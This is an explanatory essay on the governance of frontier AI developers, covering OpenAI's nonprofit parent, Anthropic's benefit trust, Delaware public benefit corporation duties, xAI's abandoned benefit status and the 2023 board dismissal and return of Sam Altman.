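# Independent boards and benefit trusts at frontier AI developers

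## The two dangers and how control of a company works

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Several of them, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, have an ordinary corporate form (Gadinis, 2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have instead each given part of the control of the company to a body outside the usual line from investors to managers. At OpenAI that body is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove every director of the business. At Anthropic it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the trust). *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published the day the company's shares began trading, reports that the trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose four of its seven directors.

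Both companies adopted these arrangements because their founders doubted that the profit motive would keep the risks of AI in check. The danger could come from investors, but it could also come from the person running the company. A body strong enough to resist investors might be able to restrain that person too. A body meant to do both is called a dual safeguard.

### A leader nobody can remove

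A power grab here means the use of AI by a leader or small group to take control they have no legitimate claim to. The chief executive of a frontier AI developer would be well placed to attempt one, because they have a say over who uses the company's strongest models, and for what, before outsiders know those models exist. No chief executive is known to have attempted this, but the existing corporate structure would make it very hard for anyone inside the company to stop one who did.

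SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, published the filing for its planned share sale on May 20, 2026. According to Fortune (2026), ordinary investors would get Class A shares with one vote each, and a small group of insiders would hold Class B shares with ten. Musk would own 42 percent of the equity and control 79 percent of the votes, and only the Class B holders could vote him out as chief executive, chairman or director. In Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called that last provision uncommon, saying that the board usually decides whether to remove a chief executive and that controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board. Musk also controls xAI, and under terms like these the other shareholders could not vote out an executive who misused the company. The filing is not evidence that Musk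 plans any misuse.

OpenAI's founders once tried to solve the same problem privately. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), relying on accounts from the co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, alleges that Sam Altman became chief executive in 2019 on the condition that he would resign if the other two thought it necessary. Such a promise works only while the person who made it is willing to keep it. OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss Altman, but when it used that power in November 2023, the dismissal lasted less than a week.

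### A release under pressure

The other danger is that a company releases an unsafe model because rivals and investors press it to. One example is OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024, although people dispute how bad it was. A Washington Post report that July, reprinted in the Sun Journal, quoted an insider who said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. A member of the OpenAI team that tests for severe risks said the company had squeezed those tests into a single week, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. A spokeswoman said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

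OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the company's own account of its testing, describes more than 100 outside testers who worked on the model from early March to late June 2024. This is compatible with the staff's complaint, because months of outside work on snapshots from different stages of training would not rule out a rushed week of internal tests at the end.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that OpenAI rushed to beat Google and that Altman personally overruled safety staff, according to Fox Business's *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The Florida Attorney General also alleges that half of a later $40 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI lifting its limit on investors' profits by early 2026. These are a plaintiff's allegations, but the pressure to hurry is harder to doubt because the companies'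 leaders have described it themselves. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the heads of the largest developers said publicly in September 2026 that AI capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. A company that paused while the rest continued could lose years of work and leave the world no safer.

### From shareholders to the chief executive

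OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets the basic rules for how they are governed. Every corporation has a charter (formally, a certificate of incorporation), which sets out its purpose, its classes of shares and their voting rights. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company or directs those who manage it, unless the charter provides otherwise. The board normally hires and fires the chief executive.

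Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove any director, or the entire board, without giving a reason. If directors serve staggered terms, for example, shareholders need a cause unless the charter waives that rule. Shareholders who want a new chief executive therefore usually have to persuade the board, or replace it and leave the dismissal to the new directors.

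Between elections, directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty towards those they serve. In an ordinary company, that means the corporation and its stockholders. Loyalty means not putting their own interests first, and care means informing themselves before they decide. Courts enforce the duty of care quite lightly, as the State of Delaware's official guide, *The Delaware Way*, explains. Under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly. Judges generally intervene over carelessness only when it amounts to gross negligence, and even then the company's charter may spare directors from paying damages.

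An AI developer's board has probably broken no duty if it read the test results, asked sensible questions and then approved a risky but lawful release. The law is more effective against directors who take the company's money than against those who risk the safety of people outside it.

A company can issue several classes of shares with different rights. Suppose there are 100 shares, of which a founder keeps 10 with ten votes each and investors hold 90 with one vote each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes and wins every election with a tenth of the equity. Such dual-class structures are common at American technology companies, including Meta and Alphabet (Fortune, 2026).

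Besides giving a class of shares extra votes, a charter can, under Delaware law, give it the right to elect particular directors, and only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. Shares with almost no monetary value can therefore elect a majority of the board, and investors who own nearly all of the company cannot remove that majority without cause.

### What a nonprofit parent or a trust changes

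A nonprofit parent changes who is at the top of this chain. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to its purpose. At OpenAI, the sitting directors choose their successors. When the nonprofit has the right to appoint the directors of a business beneath it, its board controls the board of the business, which in turn controls the chief executive. Investors can buy a share of the profits without gaining the power to replace anyone at the top.

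They also lose most of their ability to sue over how the nonprofit behaves. Typically only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of the directors' duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. The structure does not remove the influence of money either. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of the business, and many of its directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

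In the usual kind of trust, a person (the settlor) hands property to trustees, who manage it for named beneficiaries, and the beneficiaries can take bad trustees to court. A purpose trust has a stated purpose instead of beneficiaries. If a company gives such a trust a special class of shares with the right to elect directors, the trustees take over part of the shareholders' role without sharing their interest in profit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the arrangement, explains that Anthropic did this with its Class T shares, which have very little financial value. This changes less of the chain than a nonprofit parent does, because the other shareholders stay in place and keep their votes on other matters.

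A trust with no beneficiaries needs someone else who can hold the trustees to their duties. At Anthropic, the company can do this, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls this choice curious. Shareholders might well sue trustees who cost them money, but presumably not trustees who let an unsafe and profitable plan go ahead.

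### Why one body might guard against both dangers

Strong shareholders provide a real check on an executive because they can vote out a board that tolerates misconduct, and they have good reason to do so when the misconduct costs them money. But they also subject the company to commercial pressure. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the way public companies shed their social commitments "amoral drift", and they explain it partly by takeovers. A bidder offers a good price for a company, intending to raise profits by dropping its commitments. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will hardly affect the result, feels no responsibility for it, and sells. Directors who see this coming drop the commitments themselves to keep control. The company then loses its commitments even if most of its shareholders wanted to keep them.

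Founders who control the votes can ignore a takeover bid. They can also delay a product or spend money on safety without fearing that shareholders will vote them out. Defenders of dual-class shares make roughly this argument when they talk about protecting a long-term vision. But this only helps if the founder wants to be careful, since voting control also lets a founder race. It also protects the founder from discipline by investors. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026), in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, argue that this should worry even people who think Musk is the best possible leader for the company. Musk could take for himself business opportunities that come to SpaceX, or sell most of his shares and keep control. He was 54 when they wrote, in June 2026, and even if he is the right leader at that age, he may not be at 74 or 84. After that, control would presumably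 pass to heirs or trustees whom the prospectus does not name. Bebchuk and Kastiel are concerned with investors' money, but the same reasoning applies to a power grab, which could harm people who never owned shares.

The remaining option is to give power over the directors to people who answer to neither group. These overseers could remove a dangerous leader because they control the board, and they could accept a costly delay because the lost profit would not be theirs. This argument for a dual safeguard is reasonable, but its weakness is that the overseers themselves could be wrong, lazy or captured. Somebody ought to be able to correct them, yet any power to correct them is also a power to overrule them, and the people most likely to want that power are the founders and investors whom the overseers are there to restrain.

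Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call such overseers "agents without principals". The overseers have no boss, and benefit to humanity is too open-ended a goal for a company to reward them for reaching it. The usual criticism is that they will do too little, because the company needs its investors, partners and founders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits may threaten an AI company's mission more than traditional shareholders do. Fried and Reiter accept that overseers may do too little but add that they may also do too much, hurting both investors and their own mission. They place OpenAI's 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman in that category, along with a dispute at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. An override rule, which lets investors change or end the overseers' powers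 without the overseers' consent, can limit the damage when overseers do too much, but it also makes them more likely to do too little.

A board or trust also governs only one company, a limit that no design can fix. Fried and Reiter expect rivals without overseers to rush into whatever profitable business a restrained company gives up. This is a serious objection to relying on such bodies to resist commercial pressure. The objection is weaker for a power grab, because stopping a company's own chief executive from seizing power achieves something whatever competitors do.

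### Five questions for every arrangement

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and prevent or interrupt the action in time to change the outcome. Their definition also requires that these people be accountable if they fail to do so when required. The answers to five questions show how much of this capacity a particular board or trust has.

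1. What can it order? Choosing directors, dismissing a chief executive and halting a model's release are separate powers, and a body may have one without the others.
2. What does it know? Overseers who hear about problems only from the chief executive will struggle to act against the chief executive. Anthropic's trustees, for instance, can request information, but the company may withhold some of it, such as confidential customer information.
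3. Who chooses its members? One reader of *AI-enabled coups*, an online post about small groups using AI to seize power, offered the cynical scenario in which people respond to the threat by installing their own allies to supervise AI companies.
4. Who can reverse it? The answer may be investors, founders, a court or the body's own members, and it matters how many of them must agree.
5. Who can enforce its duties? A right to sue is worth little if the only people who hold it benefit from the breach.

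The answers on paper may differ from what happens in practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". However, they do not want it judged by the number of stops, and consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative. Outsiders will rarely have either number. Aprill complained to Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well these companies are governed because the law does not make them publish very much.

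## What public benefit corporation status requires of directors

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), so their directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. PBC status changes only what the directors may and must take into account, whereas a nonprofit parent or a trust puts somebody new above them. Delaware created the form in 2013. In 2020 it made the form easier for publicly held companies to adopt, according to the Grunin Center for Law and Social Entrepreneurship's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2025).

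### The three-way balance

*Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* of Delaware's General Corporation Law (sections 361 to 368) sets out the rules. A public benefit corporation (PBC) must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The benefit can be almost anything that helps, or reduces harm to, someone or something other than the shareholders in their role as shareholders.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, gives the company's public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The company's 2021 charter, which Willison (2026) quotes, referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Neither wording mentions catastrophes or puts safety ahead of speed. Directors can use the current wording to justify holding a model back, by citing the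 word "responsible", or releasing it, by citing the benefit to humanity.

Section 365(a) requires the board to manage the company in a way that balances the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter. The section does not rank or weight the three. A charter can do so, and OpenAI's has a clause that excludes shareholders' returns from consideration on safety questions.

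Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have one goal, the company's long-term value for its shareholders, and can look after customers or the public only as a means to that goal. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2024), a Meta shareholder argued that directors should also consider the harm a company does to the rest of the economy, because most shareholders also own shares in many other companies. The court rejected the argument, but directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can consider such harm for its own sake.

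Section 365(b) protects directors in two ways. First, directors owe no duty to a person based on that person's interest in the public benefit or on how the company affects them. People harmed by an AI model may have other claims against the company, but they cannot sue its directors for balancing competing interests badly. Second, a safe harbor treats directors as having done their duty to the company and its shareholders if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve."

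Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so a chief executive with billions of dollars in stock can vote on whether to delay a product and still count as disinterested. Under section 365(c), a court applying the charter's limits on damages cannot treat even a complete failure to balance by directors without a conflict as bad faith or disloyalty, unless the charter provides otherwise. Directors of a company with the usual charter would probably never pay damages for ignoring its public purpose.

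### A six-month delay in numbers

Suppose a PBC has a new model ready, and a six-month delay would cost it $3 billion in profit. Its safety team estimates a 1 percent chance that releasing the model now leads to a disaster with $1 trillion in damage. Spending those six months on safeguards would halve that chance. If the disaster happened, the company would pay for $100 billion of the damage through lawsuits and lost business, and other people would bear the rest.

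The delay costs shareholders $3 billion and lowers their chance of a $100 billion loss by half a percentage point, which is worth $500 million on average, so they are $2.5 billion worse off. If the board counts everyone's losses, the delay prevents $5 billion of expected damage for the same $3 billion, a net gain of $2 billion.

A PBC board can choose the delay for these reasons and record them. The directors have read the estimates, none of them has a private interest in the outcome, and a sensible person could agree with them. An ordinary company's board could probably choose the delay too, because courts defer to business judgments and the directors could say they were protecting the company's reputation. But they would have to justify it as good for shareholders, which would be awkward when their own figures show a loss of $2.5 billion.

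The same PBC board can usually also choose to release the model. Customers are among the people the company's conduct affects, and some of them would benefit from having the model sooner. If the directors put that benefit at $4 billion, the delay causes a combined net loss of $2 billion. They might also doubt the 1 percent estimate, or expect a rival to release a similar model next month anyway. Even a board that accepted the first calculation could probably release the model, because the statute requires directors to balance interests, not to pick the option with the largest total benefit.

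The board's position would be weaker if it had never looked at the test results, since its decision might then not count as informed. A director's position would also be weaker if they had a side deal with a customer waiting for the model. These requirements constrain how the board decides, so a careful board with bad priorities can still meet them.

If the chance of disaster were 20 percent, the expected damage from an immediate release would be $200 billion. Nobody knows whether a court would find that "no person of sound judgment would approve" such a release. In the only Delaware ruling on that phrase, the court interpreted it very narrowly.

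### Who can sue, and what they would know

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Section 367 also sets a minimum holding for plaintiffs, who at an unlisted company must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) put the OpenAI Foundation's stake at about $130 billion after the October 2025 restructuring. Since that stake was 26 percent, the company was worth about $500 billion, and plaintiffs would have needed shares worth about $10 billion.

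Shareholders of a listed company can sue over the balancing duty only if they hold at least 2 percent of its shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At a company worth $1 trillion, 2 percent would be $20 billion, so the $2 million minimum applies, which is 1/500,000 of the company. A pension fund or a rich campaigner could easily meet it, and smaller shareholders could pool their holdings. Anthropic's stock market listing therefore made it much easier for shareholders to sue over the duty.

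A claim that directors neglected the company's public purpose is harder to bring than an ordinary claim. Open Casebook's *Public Benefit Corporations* notes that shareholders need no minimum stake to sue on a company's behalf over other breaches of duty. Someone with a single share can sue over a director's self-dealing but not over neglect of the public purpose.

The statute gives no public official an enforcement role. Not For Private Gain, a group opposed to OpenAI's original restructuring plan, raised this in *An Open Letter* to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The letter argued that the officials could protect the public's interest in a nonprofit's charitable purpose but would lose that power under the plan. OpenAI later agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

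A shareholder who meets the threshold also needs to know what the board did. Section 366 requires a PBC to send its shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must cover the objectives the board has set for the public benefit, the standards the board has chosen to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and the board's own assessment of how well the company has done. The charter or bylaws may require a public statement or an outside certifier, but the statute does not.

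An AI company could release several generations of models in the two years between one statement and the next. Willison notes that a PBC does not have to file the annual public documents that American nonprofits send to the tax authorities. The charters that Willison quotes came to light only because an individual, Zach Stein-Perlman, got them from the state and shared them.

### The first court ruling

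For thirteen years, no court gave direct guidance on the duties PBC directors owe. The Delaware Court of Chancery first did so on July 29, 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco. (Amy Simmerman is one of the lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust.) The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students who want to study in the United States.

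In January 2025 MPower was about to break a promise to its lenders to keep at least $17 million in cash. Two investment funds offered $20 million. They already owned about a quarter of the shares and had lent the company nearly $109 million. The deal would let them convert that debt into shares at far below the price in the last funding round, and their stake would rise to almost 85 percent. The board gave the decision to a committee of three directors with no interest in the deal, who hired their own lawyers and a financial adviser to look for better offers. Shareholders with more than half of the stock objected and asked for a vote, but the committee approved the deal in March without holding one.

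Some of the shareholders sued, relying on a doctrine named after a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon. Under that doctrine, directors who sell control of an ordinary company must try to get shareholders the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Cook held in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026) that PBC directors have no such duty, because pursuing only the price would contradict their duty to balance competing interests. Cook left open whether judges should examine a PBC's sale of control more strictly than its everyday decisions, and dismissed the case because the safe harbor decided it either way.

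How Cook applied the safe harbor matters more for an AI developer than the point about price. The shareholders conceded that the three directors were disinterested and had not been grossly negligent, but complained that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal. Cook replied that this concerned only one of the three interests. To show that PBC directors were uninformed, even under the stricter test, plaintiffs must allege that the directors failed to inform themselves about all three.

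The shareholders also argued that there was no sign of balancing in the record. Cook answered that they had raised this too late and that they had to plead facts showing a failure to balance. They could have looked for such facts by using their right to inspect company records, but had not tried. Cook equated a decision that no person of sound judgment would approve with "waste", an old and very demanding test in corporate law. There was no waste here because a company wastes its assets only if it gets essentially nothing in return, and MPower got its money.

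If judges apply the waste test to model releases, nearly any profitable release will pass, including the one with a 20 percent chance of disaster. They may not apply it, because the test is meant for deals in which a company gives something up, and it fits poorly when the harm falls on outsiders. A judge facing a reckless release might rely on the statute's text instead. But a shareholder who sued over such a release today would have a poor chance of winning.

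A shareholder suit would also take too long. The MPower shareholders sued in August 2025, the court refused to speed up the case, and the ruling came almost a year later. By then, an AI company would long since have released the disputed model, and possibly its successor.

Lawyers for companies have welcomed the ruling. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) advises boards to keep a detailed record of how they balanced the three interests. This could help, because directors who must write down why they accepted a risk have to think about it first. *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, concludes that PBC directors "can and must balance" the three interests. The ruling now confirms that they can, and the statute requires them to. But the first court to rule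 on these duties dismissed a case in which the plaintiffs mainly wanted a better price and nobody was trying to defend the company's public purpose.

### How xAI dropped the status

A company can also give up its PBC status. In 2017, this still required two-thirds of the votes. Justia's *Subchapter XV Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) shows that section 363 then dealt with "votes required" for certain charter amendments and mergers. The 2020 amendments removed the two-thirds requirement, so the ordinary rule for charter changes now applies. The board proposes the change, and holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. Under that default, Anthropic's board, with a majority chosen by the trust, would have to propose the change, and the co-founders' company, with 50.1 percent of the general votes, could then approve it alone.

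Musk's xAI is the only frontier AI developer known to have dropped the status. It did so in Nevada, which has its own version of the form. *Filing History* (2023), from Nevada's business portal SilverFlume, records that the company was formed on March 9, 2023, as an ordinary for-profit. The Future of Life Institute dates xAI's change to a benefit corporation to April 2023. The company's charter then committed it to having a material positive effect on society and the environment overall. The press reported the change from a filing made that November, and The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* includes a report that xAI was following OpenAI and Anthropic in choosing an unusual structure.

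On paper, Nevada's reporting rules are stricter than Delaware's. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* describes a yearly assessment by an outsider and a published report on the company's public impact.

In May 2024, about thirteen months after becoming a benefit corporation, xAI amended its charter again to end that status and did not announce the change. xAI was in court against OpenAI from November 2024 and continued to describe itself there as a Nevada benefit corporation, most recently in May 2025. The legal advocacy group LASST then found the change in the company's filings. It became public in August 2025, so for over a year outsiders who relied on xAI's description were wrong about its legal duties.

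xAI acquired the social network X in March 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *xAI (company)*. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported that a holding company owned both by early 2026. Musk's SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, in a deal valued at $1.25 trillion, according to Gerut's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (2026). xAI, which had promised a positive impact on society, thus became part of an ordinary company in which Musk controls most of the votes.

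xAI is the easiest case of a company dropping public benefit status, because it was private, had a dominant founder and no trust or nonprofit that could block the change, and did not have to disclose the vote. A listed company would have to announce the proposal before its shareholders voted. Disclosure might not prevent the change, though, since the shareholders voting would be those who stand to gain from it. The status lasts only as long as the people who control the board and the votes want to keep it, and at xAI those were the people it should have restrained.

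### What permission is worth

On this evidence, PBC status lets directors be careful but hardly ever requires them to be. It offers even less protection against a leader who seeks power. A chief executive could ask the board for private use of the company's strongest model and present this as a service to humanity. If the other directors had no stake in the plan, asked for a briefing and agreed, the safe harbor might well cover them.

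Permission to weigh the public benefit against shareholders' interests still has some value when shareholders object to caution. In 2010 the Court of Chancery ruled against the founders of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, who had adopted a takeover defense to preserve its culture of public service. Craigslist was an ordinary company, and the court held that its directors could not defend that culture for its own sake at the expense of a shareholder, eBay. Directors of a PBC could openly cite public service as their reason. Their investors would also find it hard to claim surprise, because a PBC must state its status on stock certificates and in every notice of a shareholders' meeting. Anthropic described its balancing duty on the front page of its prospectus, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) listed the duty among the things for investors to follow.

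The permission matters most when somebody wants to buy the company. Suppose one bidder offers $1.2 trillion and plans to close the safety team, and another offers $1 trillion and would keep it. Directors who had decided to sell an ordinary company would have to take the higher offer. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argued in a 2014 article that PBC directors could choose the more responsible buyer, and Cook's ruling supports this. That freedom weakens the takeover pressure that Hart and Zingales blame for "amoral drift".

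The same freedom lets directors sell to the less responsible buyer. MPower's committee handed control to two investment funds against the wishes of most shareholders, and the law protected the committee. Public benefit status also does not protect directors from losing their seats. Shareholders who cannot win a lawsuit over a six-month delay can still elect a board that will not delay, unless whoever controls the votes for directors wanted the delay.

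## The attempt to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

OpenAI's investors could not vote for its directors in 2023, so the board did not need their support when it dismissed Sam Altman on November 17. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him gave up their seats. The dispute is unusually well documented because Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI later made memos, text messages and sworn testimony public.

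### The structure the board relied on

Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Its articles of incorporation commit it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, benefits all of humanity. They also bar it from working for anyone's private gain, as Not For Private Gain noted in its open letter.

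Building such systems costs far more than donors were likely to give. "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," Sutskever testified in May 2026, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. In 2019 the OpenAI nonprofit therefore set up a company beneath it, which OpenAI called a "capped-profit" company, that could offer investors and staff a share of future profits. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. The cap would have kept the largest gains from AGI out of private hands, but it did little to weaken the profit motive until investors reached it, because they still gained from every extra dollar of profit.

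The nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's business despite the nonprofit's small ownership stake. According to a figure cited in *Not For Private Gain*, the nonprofit held only about 2 percent of the equity in 2023, plus its right to profits above the caps. The board owed its fiduciary duty to the mission and decided when the company had reached AGI. A majority of the directors could add or remove board members, and the board answered only to itself, according to *Non-profit motives*, an article from the time of the crisis. OpenAI later complained that this structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the company. Microsoft, the largest investor, put in $13 billion over five years but had no board seat.

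The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The other three were not employees and held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. A majority needed four votes. Altman and Brockman were very unlikely to vote to dismiss Altman, so the other four directors all had to agree, including Sutskever, who did own equity. In 2026 he estimated his stake at about $7 billion (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

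### From the dismissal to the return

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field) describes the document and many of the private messages that followed.

The board dismissed Altman in an online meeting on Friday. In a public statement, OpenAI (2023) explained that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The statement contained no examples. The board also removed Brockman as its chairman but expected him to stay at the company and report to the new chief executive. He resigned the same day. Three more people left within hours, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki,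 according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had received no warning of the dismissal. By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company to employ people leaving OpenAI, according to court documents that California Insider describes. Nadella testified that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a rival or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

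The board also considered a merger with a competitor. In a sworn deposition on October 1, 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever recalled a proposal that weekend for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which company had approached the other first. He opposed the idea, but recalled that the other directors were much more open to it and that Toner was the most supportive. The talks ended very quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

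On Sunday, Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft, Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and other investors were working to reinstate Altman and replace the board. The directors negotiated with Altman over the weekend but could not agree on terms. That night they announced that they stood by their decision to dismiss him. They appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as OpenAI's third chief executive in three days, replacing Murati, who by then supported Altman's return.

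Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI division, and Nadella offered jobs to every OpenAI employee. On Monday, staff circulated a letter threatening to quit and follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. More than 750 of about 800 employees eventually signed, including Murati, whose name came first, and Sutskever, whose vote had made the dismissal possible. On Monday evening, Nadella called for changes to OpenAI's governance and complained that "surprises are bad," Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*.

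The two sides announced an agreement late on Tuesday, November 21. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. D'Angelo stayed as a director, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. In messages to staff, Altman and Taylor confirmed that the new board would oversee an independent review of the events and that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer. Altman added that OpenAI had lost no employees or customers.

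### What the directors held against Altman

In their second statement, on Sunday night, the directors went a little further than in the first, writing that Altman's behavior and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They still gave no examples, so for months outsiders had to guess at the reasons.

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the report itself, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the first statement had accurately given the old board's reasons. The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their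 broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Most boards that dismiss a chief executive would fail that last test, because they do not need to show that they had no other choice. The summary also leaves out what Altman had done to lose the directors' trust. The two directors on the committee that released it had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said under oath that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but outsiders cannot check their summary against the full report.

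Toner gave her own account in an interview in May 2024. Her best-known example was that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated this under oath in 2026 and added that she was used to the board not being told about things, according to Daily Journal. She also testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern that included resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

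*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* contains more specific allegations. In winter 2022, Altman is said to have told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. He also did not mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

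Two of these incidents concern safety procedures, which seems to contradict WilmerHale's finding that product safety was not the reason for the dismissal. Both accounts could be true if the directors did not think any particular product was unsafe but were alarmed that they could not rely on what Altman told them about safety checks.

The longest list of accusations came from Sutskever, in a 52-page memo that began by charging Altman with "a consistent pattern of lying". The independent directors, probably through D'Angelo, had asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He recommended dismissing Altman and sent the memo only to those three directors, as a disappearing email. He said in his deposition that if Altman had heard about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

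OpenAI's lawyer then questioned Sutskever about his evidence. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She had also told him that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior, which she had heard from another OpenAI executive. Sutskever had not asked that executive about it, or spoken to several others he named as witnesses. He had accused Altman of lying about whether a model called GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review, but conceded that he knew of this only secondhand. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but that no new facts had changed his view.

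Some firsthand support came later, at the trial in May 2026. Murati testified that she had asked Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel, about the review, and that his account did not match what Altman had told her. She also described Altman as deceptive at times, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the board. Zilis is close to Musk, the plaintiff, and has four children with him. Murati has no such tie, and she said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive.

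Altman denied the charge. According to Wang, he testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and partly blamed misunderstandings for the conflict. Sutskever's position is awkward for both sides. He still owned OpenAI shares when he testified and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had little to gain from repeating his accusations against Altman. But his criticism of the old board suited OpenAI's defense.

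Several witnesses support the narrower charge that the directors did not get information they needed. Whether Altman meant to deceive them is still in dispute.

### Why a valid legal power failed

Nobody showed that the dismissal was unlawful, and WilmerHale thought it was within the board's powers. The board also kept legal control of the company throughout the crisis. If most of the staff had left, though, the board would have controlled only some offices, a set of trained models and a workforce of perhaps 50 people.

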